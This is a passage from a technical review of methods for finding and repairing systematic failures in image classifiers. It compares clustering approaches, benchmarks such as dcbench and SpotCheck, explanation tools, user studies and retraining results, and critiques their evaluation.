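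Coverage was also easier to achieve in this test because a cluster counted as covering whichever cause was most common in it, with no 90% requirement.

The test also left out all mistakes without a presumed cause: 8% of the mistakes for gaze, 44% for closed eyes and 45% for head pose. An engineer may need the most help with these mistakes, since the simulator's settings don't explain them.

Planted faults also tend to be more obvious than natural ones. The blur, for example, had a radius of 30 pixels. Even obvious faults don't always end up in separate clusters. Alblas and colleagues' clusters of distorted dog pictures combined snow with rain. Another difference is that natural mistakes can have several causes at once. The 283 closed-eye images had 471 presumed causes between them, so at least 188 images had two. Any one cut of a tree puts each image in a single cluster, so an image with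 two causes can't appear in a separate cluster for each.

For these reasons, 97% coverage of planted faults is probably an upper limit on what a developer can expect for natural ones. A method that can't separate masks from blur is unlikely to separate subtler causes, unless, like HUDD's maps, it uses information that the planted faults don't test.

### Planted groups in dcbench and SpotCheck

Researchers can also plant a weakness through the training data and leave the test images unaltered, which is closer to how many real failures arise. The benchmark dcbench does this with 1,235 trained models, the same test cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for Domino. Each model was trained on data that makes one group hard to classify, because the data is missing most of that group's images, contains a spurious correlation or has some wrong labels. The usual score, also used in Domino's own test,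 is the share of the top ten images in a group found by the method that belong to the planted group.

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed, the k-means version of their method, to Domino on this benchmark. Yu and colleagues used 886 publicly available cases to compare Domino to three other methods. Spotlight searches for a dense region of the embedding space where the classifier's loss is high. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, reduces the classifier's last-layer representation to two dimensions and fits a mixture model to the result together with the classifier's confidence. MCSD is Yu and colleagues' own method. The scores for natural images were:

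| Comparison | Method | Rare group | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| | InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Yu and colleagues | Domino | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| | Spotlight | 29% | 32% | 43% |
| | PlaneSpot | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| | MCSD | 61% | 47% | 61% |

InfEmbed also did better than Domino on medical images and on two of the three kinds of failure in medical time series. On the third kind, wrong labels, Domino scored 90% and InfEmbed 81%. Domino's scores for natural images differ by 8 to 13 points between the two comparisons, so we can't tell from the table whether InfEmbed or MCSD is better.

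Even the best methods give a developer groups with a fair number of wrong images. At a score of 65%, three or four of the ten most typical images in a group don't belong to the planted group. Spurious correlations are especially hard to find, with a best score of 55%, although they are the failures UDIS is meant to find.

The score also depends only on the top ten images. A method could report 50 groups, 49 of them meaningless, and still score 100% if one group had the right ten images at the top.

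#### False discoveries in SpotCheck

SpotCheck, a benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, does count meaningless groups. It uses simple artificial pictures, and the network has to decide whether each one contains a square. The researchers plant blind spots, such as pictures with a certain background or object colour. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its reported groups that don't match one. Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark with a subset of its features:

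| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 85% | 7% |
| InfEmbed | 91% | 15% |

Barlow, the decision tree that splits on single features, missed more than half of the blind spots but reported few false ones. InfEmbed found the most blind spots, but about one in seven of its groups was false, twice PlaneSpot's rate. Its lead over PlaneSpot in discovery may be due to chance, since the paper gives an uncertainty of 9 points for InfEmbed and 3 for PlaneSpot. The uncertainties printed for the false discovery rates of InfEmbed and Spotlight, 62 and 55 points, are probably misprints, because rates that average 15% and 9% can't vary that much.

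According to Wang and colleagues, Plumb and colleagues found that existing methods struggled when a model had several blind spots, and developed PlaneSpot in response. One likely reason is that a method can merge two blind spots into one group. This matters because a real classifier rarely has just one weakness. A cluster tree should have some advantage, since two blind spots can occupy separate branches and a developer can look below the point where they merge. But SpotCheck's results don't include a tree built from embeddings the way UDIS builds one.

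The methods also rank differently on the two benchmarks. PlaneSpot came second on SpotCheck but last in Yu and colleagues' comparison on dcbench. Domino came second to last on SpotCheck but was the best of the three existing methods on dcbench. Doing best on one benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a method, particularly if the benchmark uses artificial images of squares.

### Judging groups when nobody knows the cause

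Yu and colleagues developed MCSD partly because benchmarks need known groups. MCSD gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ.

Here lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum is larger when the chosen images have high loss, the second is larger when they are linked to each other, and λ sets the balance between the two. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. MCSD finds one group at a time, so to find a second, the user removes the first group's images and runs it again.

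A network that recognises blond hair in CelebA was right about 76.4% of the blond people overall but only 33.8% of those in the group MCSD found. All the images sampled from that group showed men, which matches the failing group known from other research. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, accuracy was 91.0% overall and 63.3% in the group MCSD found, and the sampled images were all taken from the side. For a network that detects pedestrians and traffic lights, the groups consisted of night scenes.

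These failures are natural, and the groups are easy to describe. The images with the highest loss didn't show such clear patterns, so the links between neighbours seem to help. But an example from a group isn't enough to establish the cause. For the X-rays, a developer would still need to measure accuracy on all side views of healthy patients.

MCSD also had the highest compactness, Yu and colleagues' measure of coherence. For the blond people, its group scored 8.09, Domino's 6.07 and Spotlight's 5.71, although the classifier was less accurate on Spotlight's group (26.3%). This is weak evidence that MCSD's groups are more coherent, because MCSD maximises compactness directly.

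Yu and colleagues' better argument is that ranking the methods on dcbench by compactness gives almost the same order as ranking them using the known groups. The two rankings of the three methods other than MCSD match for rare groups and wrong labels but not for spurious correlations. Two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, so including more methods would make this check much stronger.

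Wang and colleagues' coherence scores have a similar problem. InfEmbed scored better than Domino in all 1,219 dcbench cases where it also found the planted group more precisely. But the scores are based on the distances between influence embeddings within each group, and InfEmbed is designed to keep those distances small.

Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The comparison suits CB-SLICE because the cause of the planted failure can be one of the concepts it clusters, such as the background in Waterbirds. CB-SLICE also uses the correct concept labels. The result may not carry over to causes that aren't among the concepts.

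### Whether the tree itself helps

None of these studies isolates the value of a cluster tree over flat clustering. Krishnakumar and colleagues didn't compare UDIS to k-means on the same embeddings, and Fahmy and colleagues left the comparison with k-means to future work. Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the benchmarks but used the tree-like InfEmbed-Rule only in case studies. In one case study, they planted marks in X-rays of hands. About 80% of the training images that most harmed the network's answers on the worst group had the mark, which is good evidence that the group reflected the planted cause. However, plain k-means might have found the same group.

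Attaoui and colleagues considered bottom-up clustering for their 99 pipelines but dropped it after a preliminary test on the head-pose network, where its silhouette score was much lower than those of k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN. The low score isn't a strong reason to reject it, because clusters with a high silhouette score can be useless, as they were with the military videos. For the same reason, Alblas and colleagues' choice of HDBSCAN doesn't show that this method matches causes of error best.

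Results for HDBSCAN give some indirect evidence, because it uses a tree, while DBSCAN and k-means produce flat clusters. The table shows average coverage of the planted faults across the four outside encoders, which were used without further training, calculated from Attaoui and colleagues' results.

| Algorithm | No reduction | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (flat) | 66% | 42% | 73% |
| DBSCAN (flat) | 42% | 46% | 95% |
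| HDBSCAN (tree) | 66% | 37% | 42% |

On unreduced embeddings, HDBSCAN did better than DBSCAN and as well as k-means. With UMAP, it covered less than half as many causes as DBSCAN. This may be because HDBSCAN relies on differences in density, which UMAP doesn't preserve. The results also varied by encoder. Without reduction, HDBSCAN covered 81% of the causes with ResNet-50 but 31% with VGG-16.

So a tree is no guarantee of better clusters, but these figures say little about UDIS, which builds and cuts its tree differently.

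The choice of algorithm seems to matter less for some embeddings than for others. When Wang and colleagues replaced k-means on SpotCheck, InfEmbed's discovery rate changed from 91% to 92% with DBSCAN and 89% with spectral clustering. Influence embeddings already contain information about the errors, and SpotCheck's images differ in only a few simple ways, so most reasonable algorithms may find the same groups.

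A direct test would be fairly easy to run. For each dcbench model, a researcher could build a Ward tree on the penultimate-layer embeddings, cut it into the same number of clusters as a k-means run on those embeddings, and compare how well each set of clusters matches the planted group. This would test the clusters from a single cut of the tree.

The tree should help most when the researcher also scores clusters at other levels, because a planted group of 30 images and one of 300 can each form a whole branch. But a tree of 10,000 images contains 19,999 clusters, and the best of them will usually match a planted group better than the best of 50 k-means clusters because there are more to choose from. A fair comparison would have to rank the tree's clusters without using the planted labels, report the same number of clusters from each method, and count the false discoveries.

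## Finding what a cluster's images share and repairing the model

A low-accuracy cluster is only a list of images, so developers have to work out what the images have in common and whether that shared feature causes the mistakes before they can repair the classifier.

### Heatmaps and the nearest accurate cluster

UDIS produces a heatmap for each image in a failing cluster. Krishnakumar and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the score of the predicted class. It starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, the small grids whose averages make up the embedding in their smile detector. For each map Aₖ, it calculates how much the score would rise if the map's activations rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get an importance αₖ. The heat at a position is

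max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(position)).

Suppose there are two maps, with importances 2 and −1. If their activations above a person's head are 4 and 1, the heat there is 7. If they are 1 and 3 at the mouth, the sum is −1, so the heat is 0.

In a ResNet50, αₖ is proportional to the last layer's weight on the k-th number of the embedding. The heatmap therefore splits the class score among positions, leaving out the layer's bias term and any position whose total is negative. It is coarse, with only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It also doesn't show which property of a region the classifier responds to. A bright patch over someone's hair could be a response to its colour, its length or the edge of a hat.

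For comparison, UDIS shows the high-accuracy cluster whose mean embedding is closest to the failing cluster's. A feature that appears in both, such as the objects above people's heads, can't be the whole cause of the failures. When a dataset has attribute labels, UDIS also finds the high-accuracy cluster whose mix of attributes is most similar to the failing cluster's. A difference in accuracy between those two clusters is more likely to come from something the labels don't cover.

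Comparing the images in an accurate cluster with those in a failing one is probably more useful than comparing their heatmaps. A smile detector has usually relied on the mouth when it classifies a face correctly, so the accurate cluster's heatmaps will tend to be brightest there, whatever caused the errors in the failing cluster.

### Browsing the tree

UDIS presents clusters from a single cut, but the cause of the failures may be easier to recognise one level higher or lower. *DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for browsing a whole Ward tree as nested rectangles. The tool starts with one rectangle for all the images, divides it in two in proportion to the sizes of the child clusters, and then divides each part in the same way. It shows eight clusters at first, and a slider changes the number. Clicking on a cluster enlarges it and reveals the clusters inside.

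Each rectangle shows the cluster's size, its accuracy and a sample of its images, and the user can outline the mistakes in red. If a cluster has 150 images and there is space for 30, the program picks every fifth image in tree order, so the sample covers all parts of the cluster.

In one example, the network is 57% accurate on a cluster made up mostly of human faces. Nothing obvious connects the mistakes at that level. Further down the tree, the network labels most images in one cluster "woman" or "girl" and most in another "man" or "boy", with many errors in both. This suggests that it can tell male from female faces but not adults from children. A table of which classes the network confuses would probably have led to the same conclusion.

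Bertucci and colleagues also had 20 students compare DendroMap to a grid of images arranged by t-SNE. The students weren't significantly faster with either tool. When asked to find a likely labelling error, 15 students made a reasonable choice with DendroMap and 12 with the grid. For detailed analysis, they rated DendroMap 6.1 out of 7 and the grid 5.2. However, in the task about accuracy, students looked for large groups that the classifier handled well, so the study provides little evidence on whether a tree helps people find or explain failures.

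### Descriptions written by a model

A vision-language model can describe the clusters automatically. Alblas and colleagues made a collage of ten images from each cluster and asked GPT-5 mini for five things the images had in common, in order of importance. They checked the leading words by hand for eight of their nine dog clusters and found that the words fitted between 79% and 100% of the images.

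A description can fit a cluster without explaining its errors. For the 14 dog pictures with 71% accuracy, the model's description included a centred subject, similar poses, cluttered backgrounds, low resolution or blur, and varied lighting. But its descriptions also included centred subjects for four clusters with accuracies between 87% and 96%, and a cluttered background for the dog-show pictures (93% accuracy). Blur or low resolution is therefore a better candidate explanation, although four mistakes are very little evidence.

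The model received each cluster separately, so it couldn't identify which features were unusual. A developer could instead give it images from the failing cluster and from the nearest cluster that the classifier labels accurately, and ask how they differ.

Some descriptions were also wrong or uninformative. The model described one cluster of distorted dog pictures as "indoor", although many weren't. For the military vehicles, the cluster with the lowest accuracy (44%) came almost entirely from one low-quality video. Its description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which leaves out the poor video quality.

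### Tracing errors to training images

Influence embeddings make it possible to look for the cause in the training data. Wang and colleagues add up the influence embeddings of all the images in a failing group to get a single list of numbers, v. For each training image z′ they then compute

v · μ(z′),

which is the estimated influence of z′ on the group's total loss. The most negative results belong to the most harmful training images, since removing those would lower the loss most. If v is (3, −1), a training image with the embedding (−2, 1) scores −7 and one with (1, 2) scores 1, so the first is harmful and the second helpful.

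In the hand X-ray experiment described earlier, the planted tag, stripe or blur marked the middle stage of puberty, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had that mark. If the five age groups were similar in size, about 20% of a random selection would have it.

The harmful images had the same label as the failing test images. Training images with the same label normally help, so a developer who found these at the top of the list would have good reason to inspect them. But the mark and the age group always occurred together in the training data, so the developer couldn't tell from the list which of the two caused the errors. The developer would have to notice the mark, which is easy if it is a tag but harder if it is a slight blur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to infer which feature of the harmful images causes the errors.

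### Are people's explanations right?

Two studies with people give different impressions of how easy clusters are to interpret. The first is in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which introduces SAFE, a method related to HUDD that clusters mistakes using an outside encoder. The researchers used a questionnaire to compare showing engineers 5, 10 and 15 random images from each cluster, and concluded that five were enough.

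Five images are most likely to be enough when a cluster is uniform, as SAFE's often are. For its gaze and closed-eye networks, every cluster had at least one simulator setting whose variance was 90% lower than among all the mistakes. In a mixed cluster, five random images have a 33% chance of missing a second cause that affects 20% of the images, while 15 have a 3.5% chance. Fahmy and colleagues reduce this risk in HUDD by showing each cluster as an animation of about 100 images a minute.

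Even when people can recognise what a cluster's images share, the classifier may not do badly on such images in general. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports a test of this with 15 computer science students and a network that detected objects in COCO photographs. For each group of images, a student saw 20 examples with the mistakes marked, described the kind of image on which the network does badly, and selected the examples that fitted the description. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or, as a baseline, a random sample of mistakes. Three students described each of the 60 groups, for a total of 180 descriptions.

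The researchers then used CLIP to find the images closest to each description, looked through as many as 80 of them by hand, and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They required at least 15 matching images per description and found enough for 136 descriptions.

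| Source of the group | Examples that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The 35% for random mistakes suggests that people can guess some of a network's weaknesses without clustering.

A description that fitted most of the examples was no more likely to be correct. When it fitted at least 15 of the 20, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. One likely reason is that these methods favour misclassified images, so they can pick out the few mistakes among images of a kind that the network usually gets right. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

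The two studies are compatible because SAFE's study examined how many images people need to look at, while the other checked people's conclusions against the network's accuracy. The images also differ. Most of SAFE's networks process simulated eyes and faces, which vary in a limited number of ways, while 20 everyday photographs can share many features unrelated to the errors.

The percentages in the table depend on how the researchers chose the images for checking. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that CLIP rated closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures, perhaps because CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. If the network's accuracy on images matching a description were 65%, the description would count as correct when compared with the 88% figure but wrong when compared with the 58% figure. The researchers used CLIP to select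 both sets of images so that this bias would partly cancel out, and their main findings also held when they compared against the whole class. Domino may still have had an advantage, since it uses CLIP embeddings to form its groups.

### Testing a proposed cause

To test a proposed cause, a developer can collect new images with and without the suspected feature and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If the true accuracies are 70% and 90%, about 60 images of each kind give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more images.

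When a developer compares photographs with and without a feature, the two sets should be alike in other respects. Suppose a smile detector is 70% accurate in bright sunlight and 95% accurate elsewhere, and hats make no difference. If 160 of 200 people with hats are in bright sunlight, but only 100 of 1,000 people without hats are, the detector is 75% accurate for people with hats and 92.5% accurate for people without them. Hats seem to lower accuracy by 17.5 points, but the gap disappears when the developer compares only photographs taken in bright sunlight.

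Editing the same images avoids this problem. A developer could add a hat to 100 photographs and count how many answers change. If 18 go from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, the hat probably matters, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided towards errors would occur only about once in 1,300 tries. The editing itself might cause errors, so it helps to add a different object of the same size and check for the same effect. For the X-rays, a developer could put the tag on test images from the other age groups. If the network then assigns them to the middle stage of puberty, it is using the tag.

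A simulator can produce such comparisons in large numbers. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, present SEDE, which builds on HUDD's clusters. It works in four steps:

1. Generate varied images that belong to the cluster, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the simulator's settings and keeps the best results.
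2. Generate more images that belong to the cluster and that the network gets wrong.
3. Generate similar images that the network gets right.
4. Use a rule-learning program to find the simulator settings that separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

The result is a rule such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light at an angle above 45 degrees". An engineer looking at the cluster might notice the turned heads but overlook the light. Without the variety in the first step, all the generated faces might happen to have blue eyes, and eye colour would look like part of the cause. The correctly classified images in the third step help rule out other accidental similarities.

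In the regions SEDE's rules described, the networks' accuracy fell by as much as 80%. Engineers can use a rule to estimate how often the dangerous situation will occur on the road, which they can't easily do from a folder of images. But SEDE can only express causes that correspond to a simulator setting, so it could miss a cause like the visible white teeth in HUDD's head-pose clusters.

### Retraining on similar images

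HUDD uses its clusters to choose which new images are worth labelling. For the gaze network, the procedure was:

1. Generate 72,500 new images.
2. Assign each one to the cluster that contains the most similar misclassified test image, judged by the relevance maps.
3. Limit the number of new images per cluster. If the nearest cluster is full, try the next nearest.
4. Label the selected images, 1,615 in this case.
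5. Duplicate images at random until every cluster has equally many, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones.
6. Continue training the existing network on these images together with the original training images.

The limit for a cluster is

test images × 0.3 × error rate × the cluster's share of the mistakes.

Multiplying the number of test images by the error rate gives the number of mistakes, so the limit is 30% of the mistakes in the cluster. A cluster with 300 mistakes gets at most 90 new images.

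Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD to two baselines that labelled the same number of new images but chose them at random. One baseline retrained the network on all the chosen images, and the other used only those the network got wrong. Both duplicated images to match HUDD's total, and the researchers ran the experiment ten times.

| Network's task | Accuracy before | HUDD | Random, mistakes only | Random, all |
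|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.77% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 91.65% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 66.30% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 72.02% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.63% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.63% | 96.67% |

HUDD did best on all six networks. Its largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, for facial landmarks, but choosing images at random gained 28.84 points on the same network, so the clusters account for only a small part of the improvement. HUDD's lead over the better baseline ranged from 0.3 points for traffic signs to 2.1 for closed eyes.

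Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the new images. On the head-pose network, the mistakes-only baseline added an average of just 13 different images, duplicated to make 697, and accuracy still rose by 22.7 points. Before the extra training, the eyeglasses network was only 83.7% accurate on its own training images, so it probably hadn't finished learning. A third baseline that continued training on the original images alone would show how much the extra training contributed.

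HUDD's lead may also be overstated, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same test images whose mistakes had formed the clusters. HUDD selects new images that resemble those mistakes, while the baselines don't. A fairer comparison would use a second test set that wasn't used to select images.

A developer should also check the accuracy of the other clusters after retraining. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* warns that trying to improve accuracy on one group can lower it on others, particularly if the diagnosis was wrong.

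### When more images will not help

Retraining on more images can't fix errors caused by a missing class. The gaze network, for example, had eight classes but none for eyes looking straight ahead. New images of such eyes would have to be given one of those eight labels, so the network would be trained on more wrong labels. Fixing this requires adding a ninth class and relabeling the existing images. Another cluster contained closed eyes, which have no gaze direction and also need their own class.

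A third cluster showed faces in unlikely positions, which the simulator produced because the engineers couldn't control it precisely enough. The sensible repair is to improve the simulator, since training on more such faces would prepare the network for situations that rarely occur.

Bertucci and colleagues give an example where the problem is the task itself. In the cluttered ImageNet photographs at the bottom of one low-accuracy branch, the label and the network's prediction often referred to different objects. One picture of people on a bench was labeled "sunglasses", and the network predicted "park bench". Both objects were in the picture, so an object detector, which can report several objects at once, would suit these images better than a classifier with more training.
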